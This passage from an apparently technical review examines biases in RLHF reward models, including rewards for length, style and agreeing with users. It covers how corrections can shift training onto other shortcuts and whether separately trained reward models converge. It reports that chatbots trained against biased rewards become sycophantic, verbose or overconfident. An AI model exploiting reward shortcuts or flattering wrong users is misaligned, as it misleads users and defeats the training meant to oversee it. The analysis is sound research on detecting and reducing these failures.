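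For the same reason, lower accuracy on some pairs can be a sign of success. Wang, Donoway and Murfet estimated how each training pair affected performance on RM-Bench, reweighted the pairs, and retrained the reward model. Accuracy rose by 14.2 points on Hard pairs, fell by 14.0 on Easy pairs, and changed by only 1.5 on Normal pairs, where style doesn't indicate the better response. The new model judges content about as well as before but depends less on style. Much of the earlier accuracy on Easy pairs must therefore have come from style.

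### Surface cues in the benchmarks

Preference benchmarks also contain shortcuts. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model propose surface patterns in RewardBench 2, each written as a short test that a computer can run, such as whether an answer exceeds 300 words. They kept the patterns that predicted the labels in both the discovery data and held-out data. The table's odds ratio is the odds of the given label when the pattern is present, divided by the odds when it is absent.

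| Domain | Cue in the answer | Label | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected | 6.4 |
| Focus | More than three bullet points | Rejected | 6.1 |
| Safety | Words of apology | Chosen | 25.5 |
| Maths | "let me help you solve this step by step" | Chosen | 22.7 |
| Factuality | Markdown headings | Chosen | 2.8 |
| Ties | Much longer than the prompt | Rejected | 2.0 |

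In the remaining domain, on following precise instructions, none of 95 candidate patterns passed.

The published figures for the Focus subset of RewardBench 2 imply that answers of up to 300 words are chosen about 58% of the time, compared with 18% for longer answers. A reward model that only penalised length would therefore do well on Focus. This makes RewardBench 2 a less reliable check on whether a length correction preserves good judgment, and may help explain why some high-scoring models penalise padding. Other cues are partly legitimate. For example, an apology often accompanies a refusal, which is the right response to many of the safety prompts.

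Ravuru and Srivastava didn't test any reward models on these cues, and a model doesn't necessarily use every cue in the data. They separately edited ten cues out of a dataset about whether one sentence implies another, without changing the meaning, and measured how the predictions of two text classifiers changed. BERT relied on nine of the cues and RoBERTa on six, but neither relied on the cue with an odds ratio of 10. For a reward model, the equivalent test would be to trim a Focus answer from 320 words to 290 without changing its content and see whether the score rises.

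## Agreement and house style, and what happens when a shortcut is removed

Agreement is harder to detect than length because it depends on what the user said, not only on the answer, and whether agreeing was a mistake depends on the facts. Fein and colleagues found that subtracting one direction from the last hidden state worked fairly well for length and hedging but failed for agreement. They also found a bias towards text typical of particular language models, which they expect to be hard to remove in the same way.

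### Following a user who is wrong

To test for agreement, Fein and colleagues used multiple-choice questions on which a reward model scored the right option highest. They then added a suggestion to the prompt, in the form "I think the answer is X", and scored the options again. The table shows what percentage of the time each reward model followed the suggestion.

| Reward model | Wrong suggestion | Right suggestion |
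|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3 | 60.2 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3 | 99.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1 | 84.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8 | 89.3 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7 | 95.9 |

If the suggestion had no effect, the columns would show 0 and 100. AllenAI-Llama-8B almost always follows a user who is right, but more than half the time it also follows a user who is wrong. DeBERTa drops the right answer 40% of the time even when the user has just endorsed it, so the added sentence seems to disturb its scores in general. Adding a neutral sentence instead would show how much of each figure comes from agreeing with the user.

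The restriction to questions that the model "can answer" also lets through lucky guesses, since a model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time. Four of the five models followed wrong suggestions most often on maths, where the rate reached 87% for DeBERTa and 76% for AllenAI-Llama-8B. DeBERTa is no better than chance at telling right maths solutions from wrong ones of similar length, so many of its reversals on maths probably involve guesses. A stricter filter would require the right option to win by a clear margin, or in every order of the options.

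The labels are a plausible source of the bias. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2024) found that people were more likely to choose an answer if it matched the user's views, and that both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. A reward model trained on such labels learns to reward both agreement and accuracy because both predict what people choose.

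Factors other than the labels also influence how often a reward model follows wrong suggestions. The three Skywork models share a training recipe but have different base models, and their rates range from 24% to 43%. The smallest model has the highest rate, perhaps because it encodes less knowledge about the answers.

### What it costs to remove agreement

To correct the bias, Fein and colleagues computed a direction from pairs of replies to the same suggestion, one agreeing with it and one giving a different answer. They then subtracted this direction and repeated the test. The next table also covers questions the model originally got wrong, where following a correct suggestion is an improvement. The figures are averages over four datasets, weighted equally.

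| Reward model | Follows a wrong suggestion | Accepts a right correction |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 67.3 → 64.4 | 43.5 → 29.0 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 51.9 → 50.1 | 81.8 → 28.0 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 45.6 → 34.8 | 47.3 → 25.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 29.3 → 24.5 | 39.2 → 26.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 25.8 → 18.3 | 43.6 → 25.7 |

Every model lost more helpful agreement than harmful agreement. In AllenAI-Llama-8B, the edit removed most of the helpful agreement and almost none of the harmful agreement, which rose from 76% to 89% on maths. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024) reports a more favourable result, that penalties based on linear probes reduce sycophancy. The two findings are compatible, because a method can reduce sycophancy and still remove too much helpful agreement.

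Geometry explains how an edit can do this kind of damage. Let q be the direction in which quality increases and p the direction to be removed, both of length 1, with a cosine of c between them. Suppose the score reads quality alone, so that w = q. Removing p changes the reward head to

w′ = q − c p

and one unit of quality now earns

w′ · q = 1 − c²

With a cosine of 0.6, only 64% of the reward for quality survives. With 0.3 it would be 91%, and with 0.9 only 19%.

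The edit can also create a new bias, just as removing a mixed length direction can make a head penalise length. Suppose the first entry of the hidden state is quality and the second is a deferential tone, with q = (1, 0) and p = (0.6, 0.8). The edit changes the head from (1, 0), which gives tone no weight, to (0.64, −0.48), which penalises deference. Multiplying all the scores by 1/0.64 would restore the full reward for quality but raise the penalty on deference from 0.48 to 0.75.

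Fein and colleagues don't report the cosine between agreement and quality in any of the five models, so the size of this effect is unknown. The original head in this example would also have looked biased in a test, because moving the hidden state along p raises the head's score by 0.6 even though the head rewards only quality.

### A shortcut or a misapplied value

Agreeing with the user is often right. When a user asks for a formal tone or says which of two designs they like, their preference determines the right answer. Even on factual questions, the user's belief is evidence.

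Suppose a reward model is right on 70% of four-option questions and the user on 80%, and that their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. When they disagree, the user is right 57% of the time, the model 33%, and neither 10%. Under these assumptions, the best policy is always to follow whichever of the two is right more often, so the model should follow this user's suggestion but ignore it if the user were right on only 60% of questions.

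A fixed bonus for agreement therefore reflects a reasonable value but ignores whether the user is likely to be right. A reward model usually can't tell how reliable a user is, but it may have information about whether a particular claim is true. Fein and colleagues tested this by training a linear classifier on the last hidden state to distinguish agreement with correct claims from agreement with incorrect ones. The AUC was 0.77 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, between 0.57 and 0.61 for three other models, and 0.49 for DeBERTa, which is about chance.

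Skywork-Qwen-8B also follows wrong suggestions least, and DeBERTa follows them most. Ranking the five models by either measure gives the same order, except that one neighbouring pair is swapped. Five models are too few to establish a pattern, but the results suggest that the weaker models mainly lack a usable signal of when the user is wrong. If so, subtracting agreement can't help, because it removes the bonus for agreeing without supplying the missing signal. The classifier may understate the information the models contain about which claims are false, since it relies on a single direction to mark false claims across unrelated subjects.

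### House style

Language models differ in their habits of phrasing, and a reward model may favour some of these habits. To measure this, Fein and colleagues took 4,800 answers by 24 language models and computed how predictable each answer was to ten language models. For a model m, the measure is

style score = s_m − median of s over the other nine models

where s is the log-probability that a model assigns to the answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. A high score means that m finds the text more predictable than the other models do, so the text resembles what m would write.

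The researchers then correlated these style scores with the rewards. The correlations averaged 0.08 to 0.12 in absolute value in each of the five reward models, but some were larger. All five tended to give higher rewards to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.37. The most negative correlation was −0.23, between DeBERTa's rewards and the style scores for Gemma-2-9B. A correlation of 0.37 corresponds to about 14% of the variance in the ranking of rewards.

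The figures don't show that reward models favour text resembling their own base model's. The correlation between reward score and how typical the text is of the base model is −0.05 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B and 0.06 for Skywork-Qwen-8B. Skywork-Qwen-8B's scores correlate more with text typical of Llama 3.1, at 0.17.

The correlations may partly reflect the quality of answers rather than their style. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct belongs to the same family as the favoured 7B model, yet its correlation is negative in all five reward models, sometimes only slightly. A preference for good answers would explain this difference better than a preference for the family's phrasing, which should favour both models, because a stronger language model probably assigns good answers higher probability than a weak one.

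The measurement also pools answers to different prompts, although a reward model's scores have an arbitrary zero point for each prompt. If prompts with high-scoring answers also tend to get answers typical of Qwen2.5-7B, reward and style score will correlate even if the reward model ignores style when comparing answers to the same prompt. Each prompt in the data had two answers, so the researchers could check this by correlating the difference in reward with the difference in style score. A stronger test would have several language models rephrase one answer without changing its content.

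Fein and colleagues group this bias with the agreement bias as too complex for a linear edit. They base this on a separability test, not on an attempt to correct the bias. A linear classifier could detect style with an AUC of 0.66 to 0.85, and removing one direction lowered the AUC to about 0.53 in four of the models and 0.62 in Skywork-Llama-8B. These results look much like those for length and hedging, so a linear edit may be worth trying.

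### When a correction moves the problem

Even if an edit removes a shortcut from the reward head, training will still push the chatbot toward other ways to raise its score. Lamparth and colleagues call it reward bias substitution when correcting one bias makes the chatbot exploit another.

Their main example is a length penalty. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against Skywork-Llama-8B, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens, with four runs per setting. The table compares the runs with no penalty to those with the 8-point penalty.

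| Measure | No penalty | 8 points per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have called the penalty a success. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at the original chatbot's levels, so the penalty caused the damage.

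How it did so is less clear. Lamparth and colleagues say that the pressure moved from length to confidence, because hedging takes extra words and reward models penalise it anyway. But confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, so most of the overconfidence seems to come from worse answers. Having less room to work out an answer could cause that without any shift towards confidence. Training a chatbot with the same length penalty and a separate penalty on unjustified confidence would help distinguish the two explanations.

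It is also hard to predict which shortcut will replace the one removed. Lamparth and colleagues studied 14,375 replies by eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the prompt and the model. Yet in the training experiment, a length penalty had no significant effect on how often the chatbot gave in to users, although this difference suggests it might increase sycophancy.

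### The possible outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify corrections by how they change the trained chatbot's true quality and by whether they shift any unwanted feature other than the one targeted.

| True quality | Other unwanted features stay the same | Another unwanted feature shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
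| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The length penalty falls in the bottom right cell. Another category covers corrections whose outcome depends on the data used to fit them. In a simulation where the reward rose faster than linearly with one feature, changing that feature's average in the fitting data changed the outcome from a contaminated success to a harmful substitution.

### Why a fixed test set cannot tell them apart

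The central theorem states that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can always distinguish success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the researcher knows the true quality of every answer.

The proof uses an example in which each answer has three features, which we can call length, confidence and quality. Each feature has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and the three are unrelated in the test set. People care only about quality, but the reward model adds up all three. The correction removes length, so the new reward is confidence plus quality.

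Suppose we train a chatbot on each reward. In the standard theory of RLHF, with β = 1 and normally distributed features, a feature's average after training is the sum of its correlations with the rewarded features, including its correlation of 1 with itself if it is rewarded. Dropping length from the reward therefore subtracts the correlation between length and confidence from average confidence, and the correlation between length and quality from average quality. These effects depend on how the features correlate in the starting chatbot's answers, and the test set contains no information about that.

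| Length and confidence (correlation) | Length and quality (correlation) | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Each row shows a different starting chatbot. All four rows use the same reward model, correction and test set, so their benchmark scores are also the same.

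This table uses a correlation of −0.5 between length and confidence, while the published proof uses +0.5. With the published value, confidence falls when the reward for length is removed. The definition also counts this as substitution because it covers any shift in an unwanted feature, but it would be odd to call a drop in unjustified confidence contamination. Reversing the sign leaves the proof intact and gives the case developers worry about, in which unjustified confidence rises.

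The theorem shows that the four outcomes can look identical, but not how often they do. It also relies on test answers that differ from the starting chatbot's own. If the test answers come from that chatbot and β is known, a researcher can estimate the outcome by giving more weight to answers with high rewards. This estimate becomes unreliable when training leads the chatbot to write answers it rarely wrote before, which is when reward hacking is most likely.

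A second theorem states that also having the answers of the two trained chatbots is enough to identify the outcome. This follows almost directly, because the categories are defined by changes in those answers. In practice, the researcher also needs to know the true quality and have a complete list of unwanted features. Even then, the researcher can't detect a change that leaves the average the same, and if the list is incomplete, they can't detect a shift onto a missing feature.

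### What the published corrections report

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, though sometimes the drop appeared only when they repeated the evaluation. Twelve others reported better quality in trained chatbots or selected answers, but didn't report whether other unwanted features changed, which is needed to rule out substitution. The remaining 13 didn't measure the effect on quality at that stage. None of the 30 measured the trained chatbot's confidence. Many of these corrections may work well, but the survey found too little evidence to tell.

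One of the five is *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), which fits a curve of score against length over many prompts and subtracts it. With all prompts pooled, this reduced the average correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04 in five reward models. But best-of-n sampling compares answers to the same prompt, and within a prompt the four newer models ended up favouring shorter answers. In three of them, the new correlation was stronger than the original. On maths questions, AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy in choosing among 64 answers fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

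Fein and Lamparth worked on both studies, and the five also include their own length correction, which made AllenAI-Llama-8B's choices worse on open-ended prompts.

### Measurements that would settle the matter

The most useful addition would be to train one chatbot on the original score and another on the corrected score, or to use each score to select answers by best-of-n sampling. The researcher would then report true quality, length, confidence and sycophancy under each score, including any traits the correction didn't target. Lamparth and colleagues also recommend repeating this with a starting chatbot from a different family, since the proof shows that the starting chatbot alone can change the outcome.

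A correction that shrinks the spread of the scores also weakens training, because halving every reward has the same effect as doubling the penalty for moving away from the starting chatbot. In Skywork-Llama-8B, Fein and colleagues' correction for hedging reduced the average gap between chosen and rejected answers from 20.2 to 5.2. Unless the training algorithm rescales rewards, a chatbot trained on the corrected scores would change much less, and it might show less bias only because it had learned less overall.

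When a correction lowers quality, applying it at partial strength helps to find the reason. If quality improves at some intermediate strength, the full correction went too far. If quality falls steadily as the strength increases, the removed feature probably carried useful information for that chatbot. This test would suit agreement well. Given the geometry above, quality should fall steadily if agreement and quality share a direction, and no strength of correction would then improve it.

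### Separating quality from shortcuts during training

Some methods try to keep shortcuts out of the score from the start. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trains two reward heads on the same hidden state, one to correlate with length and the other to be independent of it. Developers discard the length head before they train a chatbot. By the standard of the substitution test, the method's weakness is that it targets only length, so the remaining head can still reward confidence. That head's score is also independent of length on the training answers, but may not be on the chatbot's answers.

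*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) targets many shortcuts at once without having to name them. It adds pairs in which one answer was written for a different prompt and labels that answer as the loser. A long or well-formatted answer now loses whenever it is off topic, so features that don't depend on the prompt predict the label less well. This should leave fewer shortcuts for a chatbot to switch to. The method probably does little about agreement, because whether an answer agrees with the user depends on the prompt. An answer that agrees with some other user's claim is off topic, so the added pairs don't train the reward model to stop rewarding agreement.

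Factored causal representations, a proposal from January 2026, split the reward model's hidden state into two parts. One is meant to hold what causes people's preferences and the other to hold everything else, and the reward head reads only the first. Deciding what belongs in each part is difficult. If labellers prefer agreement, then agreement is one of the causes of their choices, and learning the split from those choices gives no basis for excluding it. Lamparth and colleagues argue more generally that separating causes from correlates takes assumptions that preference data alone can't justify. A factored model would therefore need the same tests on trained chatbots as a model with a simple edit.

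*BiasReducer*, which edits the reward head of a finished model, comes closest to those tests. Liu and colleagues trained one chatbot against a reward model built on Mistral 7B and another against the same reward model with their edits. Claude Sonnet 5 then rated the chatbots' answers for quality from 1 to 10, and for unnecessary verbosity and sycophancy.

| Chatbot | Reward used | Quality | Verbosity | Sycophancy | Words |
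|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Before training | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| | Original | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| | Edited | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Before training | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| | Original | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| | Edited | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

The original reward made both chatbots wordier and more sycophantic, and the edited reward avoided most or all of this without lowering quality. Weaker training can't fully explain the difference, because verbosity and sycophancy in Llama-3.2-3B fell below their levels before training, and quality in Qwen3-4B rose more with the edited reward than with the original.

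But the edits can target length, verbosity and sycophancy directly, so improvements in those three don't rule out a shift to another shortcut. In the length-penalty experiment, the damage appeared in confidence and factual accuracy, and a judge's overall rating could easily miss confident errors. Training chatbots against the edited reward and testing them on trivia questions with known answers would check both confidence and accuracy.

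The edits are also less specific than their names suggest. The detectors' correlation with the attributes they are named after averages only 0.55, or about 30% of the variance. Each edit removes the direction in which the hidden states vary with the detector, and that direction includes anything that tends to accompany the attribute, possibly quality. When Liu and colleagues instead removed the narrower direction that the autoencoder had learned for each attribute, the average gains on three benchmarks were about half a point, compared with 6 to 16 points for the original edits.

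Like RM-Bench's Hard pairs, the benchmark Arena-StyleConflict can't show whether the broader edits go too far. In each of its 1,000 pairs, people preferred the shorter answer, and the other was at least 1.3 times as long with at least as much formatting. A rule that always picked the shorter answer would therefore score 100%. The full method raised average accuracy on these pairs from 32.8% to 50.8%.

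## Whether independently trained reward models converge

A shortcut in one reward model does less harm if other models don't share it, because a developer can then catch it by comparing scores or dilute it by averaging them. If reward models with nothing in common judged answers the same way, their judgments would be less likely to be accidents of training, but most reward models have a lot in common.

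### Choices, rankings and geometry

Two reward models can converge by making the same choices on a set of test pairs, ranking all answers in the same order, or arranging the answers in the same way in their hidden states, and each kind of convergence has its own measure.

The measure for choices is the agreement rate, the share of pairs on which both models prefer the same answer. A high rate between accurate models may only reflect that both are usually right. If each is right on 90% of pairs, they must agree on at least 80%, and they would agree on 82% if their mistakes were unrelated. Agreement well above 82% means that they tend to make the same mistakes.

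For full rankings, researchers often use Kendall's τ:

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Here C is the number of pairs of answers that the two models rank in the same order, and D is the number they rank in opposite orders. If the models agree on 80% of all possible pairs, τ is 0.6.

Hidden states are harder to compare, because entry 17 in one network has no particular relation to entry 17 in another, and the two vectors may not even have the same length. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) therefore compares the relations among answers. For each model, the researcher subtracts the average hidden state and computes the dot product of every two answers' hidden states. This produces a table K for the first model and a table L for the second. *RL's Razor* (2025) gives the formula:

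CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ · ‖L‖)

⟨K, L⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖K‖ is the square root of ⟨K, K⟩. CKA is thus the cosine of the angle between the two tables. It ranges from 0 to 1 (*Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment*, 2025). Rotating or doubling all of a model's hidden states does not change CKA.

Suppose two reward models compute the same hidden state for every answer, with one entry for accuracy and one for length. The first model's reward direction is (1, 0) and the second's is (0, 1). In every pair of a benchmark, the more accurate answer is also the longer one, so the models agree on 100% of the pairs. They then score four new answers to one prompt:

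| Answer | Hidden state | First model's score | Second model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | (9, 3) | 9 | 3 |
| D | (8, 9) | 8 | 9 |
| E | (4, 6) | 4 | 6 |
| F | (1, 8) | 1 | 8 |

The first model ranks them C, D, E, F, and the second ranks them D, F, E, C. They agree on the order of only two of the six pairs, so τ is (2 − 4) / 6, or −0.33. Their CKA is still 1 because their hidden states are identical. Two models can therefore agree perfectly on a benchmark and have identical geometry, yet produce rankings that disagree on most pairs.

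Accuracy on real benchmarks is low enough to allow this kind of disagreement. On *RMGAP* (2026), which tests reward models on diverse preferences, one of the strongest models picks the preferred answer in 70% of pairs. Two models with that accuracy could agree on as few as 40% of the pairs. On the harder task of picking the best of four answers, the top model is right about 49% of the time.

### How similar the rankings are

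Christian and colleagues computed Kendall's τ between the token rankings of their ten reward models on the question about the greatest thing ever. The correlations were all positive but varied widely. Rankings tended to be more similar between models that were close in size or shared a developer or base model.

A positive τ over a whole vocabulary is weak evidence that two reward models share values. Suppose a fifth of the tokens are words and the rest are fragments and code. If both models score every word above every other token but otherwise order the tokens at random, their τ is 0.32. Restricting the comparison to words with a clear meaning would show how far the models agree about values.

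To explain the differences, the researchers regressed the correlations on similarity in base model, developer, parameter count and RewardBench rank. Each predicted the correlations on its own. Christian and colleagues (2026) attributed 27% of the variance to the base model. But when all four were included together, similarity in RewardBench rank accounted for almost all of the explained variance. The best regression kept rank and base model, with coefficients of 0.69 and 0.05, and explained 80% of the variance.

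Rank is difficult to separate from base model in this sample. The three 27-billion-parameter Gemma models rank 2nd, 3rd and 5th, and the three built on Llama 3.1 rank 10th, 11th and 12th, so models with neighbouring ranks usually share a base model and a size.

The percentages may also be partly an artefact of comparing models with themselves. The regression used the flattened table of correlations, in which each of the ten models correlates perfectly with itself, and all four similarity measures also equal 1 for these self-comparisons. If the self-comparisons were left in, they would produce a good fit even if every two different models agreed equally well. In that case, with the published ranks, closeness in rank would explain 80% of the variance. The base model would explain 26% if Llama 3, 3.1 and 3.2 count as separate bases, or 10% if they count as one. Both reported figures are close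 to these, so the 27% is weak evidence that the base model matters until somebody repeats the regression without the self-comparisons. The controlled runs in which Llama and Gemma learned from identical pairs are better evidence.

### One training recipe, several base models

Training data does not fully determine a reward model's flaws. Fein and colleagues tested three Skywork models that shared a recipe but had different base models. All three penalised padded solutions, unlike the older DeBERTa model, but their biases differed in strength. For example, the correlation between the stated confidence they favoured and their accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.35. The smallest Skywork model has less than a tenth of the parameters of the other two, so model size may explain part of the spread.

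*Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) selects cases on which reward models strongly disagree and checks which ones agree with a reference judge. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter Gemma model agreed with the judge in 91.6% of its cases, while Skywork's model built on Llama 3.1 8B agreed in 44.1%. According to *AdaJudge* (2026), these two models had the same training data and objective. Models trained on the same data can thus judge contested cases very differently, though these two again differ in size.

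The tournament also suggests that a shared recipe can push different base models in the same direction. Three models from Skywork's newer series, built on Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, agreed with the judge in only 37.6%, 26.0% and 24.9% of cases. The last of these led RewardBench 2. When two models disagree about a pair, only one can agree with the judge, so the average has to be close to 50% however good the models are, and a score of 24.9% doesn't mean that a model is wrong three quarters of the time. The three models may share an error, or the judge may favour something that their training data discouraged, such as longer answers.

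Swapping one reward model for another can also change the results in practice. In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) used rewards to steer a chatbot's choice of each next token. With scores from a Skywork model, the results deteriorated quickly as they steered more strongly. When they rescored the same answers with another model, UltraRM, the results were stable but barely improved. The two models may still rank the answers the same way, since a difference in the spread of their scores could have the same effect.

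### Ensembles and the errors they share

The most controlled evidence on convergence comes from research on ensembles, groups of reward models whose scores a developer combines. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained five versions of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of training text. They then turned each version into a reward model five times, again changing only the seed. At each size, the resulting 25 reward models had almost the same accuracy on held-out preference pairs. For the largest size, with three billion parameters, accuracy on a helpfulness dataset averaged 69.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points.

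The models differed much more when picking the best of several new chatbot answers. The table shows how often two of the largest models picked the same answer.

| Number of answers | Same pretraining seed | Different pretraining seed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86.0% | 81.2% | 50.0% |
| 4 | 74.6% | 66.6% | 25.0% |
| 8 | 63.5% | 53.6% | 12.5% |
| 16 | 54.7% | 43.6% | 6.3% |
| 32 | 46.6% | 34.5% | 3.1% |

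Changing the random seed in pretraining makes a difference even when the architecture, text source and preference data stay the same. The effect shrinks as the models grow. With 16 answers, the gap between the two columns is 21 points for the smallest models and 11 for the largest. The largest models have only three billion parameters, so it isn't clear whether the gap would disappear in current models.

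Two models with different pretraining seeds agree on 81% of pairs, although each agrees with people on only 69%. If their disagreements with the human labels were unrelated, they would agree with each other on about 57%. The comparison is rough because the two figures were measured on different answers, and some of the disagreement with people comes from noise in the labels that no model could predict. Still, it suggests that the models agree with each other much more than their accuracy explains.

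Each model also overrates the answers it selects. When a model chose the best of 32 answers, it scored its choice 1.71 points above the average answer. That gain was 89% as large when scored by models with the same pretraining seed, and 81% as large when scored by models with a different one. In summarisation, reinforcement learning against one of the models increased the disagreement, especially between models with different pretraining seeds.

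Combining five models helps because some of their errors cancel out. When the largest reward models chose among 64 summaries, a single model's choices beat the untuned chatbot's summaries 85.3% of the time. Averaging five models raised this to 87.3% when they shared a pretraining seed and to 90.0% when their seeds differed.

Errors that all five models share do not cancel out. After a chatbot was trained against an ensemble for helpfulness, about half of its answers were lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the preference data, where people had chosen and rejected lists equally often. Training against three of the five members individually had a similar effect. In summarisation, training against the ensemble doubled the length of the summaries, and its individual members also favoured longer ones. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves the chatbot's answers far from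 the preference data, to a region where all the models extrapolate in the same wrong direction. If so, the models' agreement would wrongly suggest that their scores are reliable there.

Shared errors also weaken evaluation. The win rates above come from a larger reward model trained on the same preference data. PaLM 2, a judge that was not trained on these data, detected more reward hacking.

*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) found a large spread in scores even among reward heads that shared one network. It trained ten heads on that network with the same preference data, and the variance of their scores for the same answer averaged more than 4. Only the heads were trainable, with 2,048 weights each. For a linear head on fixed hidden states, only one set of weights minimizes the Bradley-Terry loss if the data is varied enough, so much of the spread probably comes from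 random starting weights that training had not yet corrected. Some of it may be harmless, because the zero point of the scores is arbitrary for each prompt. The paper therefore also examines how much the gap between accepted and rejected answers varies across heads.

### Agreement from shared materials

Public reward models are much less independent than their number suggests. Skywork's Gemma and Llama models learned from the same 80,000 pairs. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) notes that the 70-billion-parameter INF-ORM also used these pairs, with GPT-4o labels for how much better each chosen answer was than the rejected one. The ten models in the token search include three from Skywork and URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, which *AdaJudge* describes as an extension of a Skywork reward model. ArmoRM learned partly from GPT-4's ratings. Two models can therefore agree because they started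 from the same network, learned from the same pairs, or learned from the same AI's judgments.

Shared origins reduce how much a consensus is worth. If m models' errors have equal variance and correlate with each other at ρ, averaging them reduces random error only as much as averaging

m / (1 + (m − 1) ρ)

independent models would. With ten models and a correlation of 0.6, this comes to about 1.6.

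Reward models can also agree because their training labels share an unwanted bias. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on preference labels with a deliberate gender bias, and standard reward models largely reproduced it. Models trained independently on these labels would probably share the bias, and a benchmark with labels from the same source would count their biased judgments as correct.

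The same paper compares standard reward models with a scorer built quite differently. The researchers divided Anthropic's constitution for Claude into 329 criteria and scored answers with a weighted sum of 89 of them. When Gemma or Qwen judged the criteria, this sum agreed with standard reward models on questions involving helpfulness and harm about as often as those models agreed with one another. Agreement was lower when GPT-OSS judged the criteria, and lower on the paper's other tests. This is better evidence of convergence than agreement between two Skywork models, because the sum has no reward head and its parts have explicit meanings. But a language model scored the criteria and also supplied the rankings that set their weights, so preferences that language models share could still explain the result.

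Reward models probably also agree with each other less when the answers are close in quality. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) didn't measure this, but it found that reward models' scores track people's average ratings much less well among answers that people consider about equally good. If agreement between models falls too, benchmarks with an obvious winner in each pair would make models look more alike than they are on open-ended questions.

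### Looking inside two reward models

Nadaf also compared how Skywork and ArmoRM arrive at their scores, using layer-projection curves, which trace how the gap between two answers' scores forms through the network. The two models' curves correlated at 0.85 for helpfulness, 0.81 for safety and 0.84 for correctness. Each figure comes from a single pair of answers, and Nadaf presents them as a reason for a larger study, not as a general result.

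Such correlations are easy to get, because almost any two curves that start near zero and end high will correlate. For example, a straight line and a curve that rises with the fourth power of depth correlate at 0.87, even though the line reaches half its final height at 50% of the network's depth and the curve at 84%. Comparing Skywork's curve for one pair with ArmoRM's curve for an unrelated pair would give a baseline. The two models are also closely related, since both come from Llama 3 models with eight billion parameters.

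Similar curves also don't show that the scores depend on the same properties of a response. In Nadaf's tests of bias, Skywork penalised confident wording and heavy formatting, while ArmoRM rewarded both. Each test used only two pairs, so this contrast is no more reliable than the correlations.

Very few published studies compare the hidden states of separately trained reward models. Researchers use centered kernel alignment (CKA), a measure of how similar two sets of representations are, in related areas. For example, *DCRL* (2026) applies it to a chatbot and its reward model during training, but it compares embeddings of the text they produce, not their hidden states.

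A high CKA between two reward models would be hard to interpret if they shared a base model. *PRISM* (2026) compared three language models before and after reinforcement learning and found a CKA above 0.998 at every layer. If reward training also changes representations so little, two reward models built on Llama 3.1 would have almost identical representations because both would still be close to Llama's.

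Using too few texts also inflates CKA. If two models' hidden states were random and unrelated, with d entries each, their CKA on n texts would be about d / (d + n). That is 0.98 for 4,096 entries and 100 texts, the number in each of *PRISM*'s samples. Real hidden states vary mostly along fewer directions, so the inflation is usually smaller, but a comparison still needs either far more texts than entries or a version of CKA that corrects for the inflation.

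CKA can also be too low. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that two networks can match exactly in a weaker sense, concerning the information they need for a task, without having a high CKA. Suppose two models each have one entry for accuracy and one for length. The entries are uncorrelated and equally variable in the first model, and the second model is the same except that it multiplies the length entry by three. Their CKA is only 0.78, although dividing one weight in the second reward head by three would give the models identical scores. The paper also notes that a CKA value applies only to the inputs in the sample.

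### An experiment that would fill the gap

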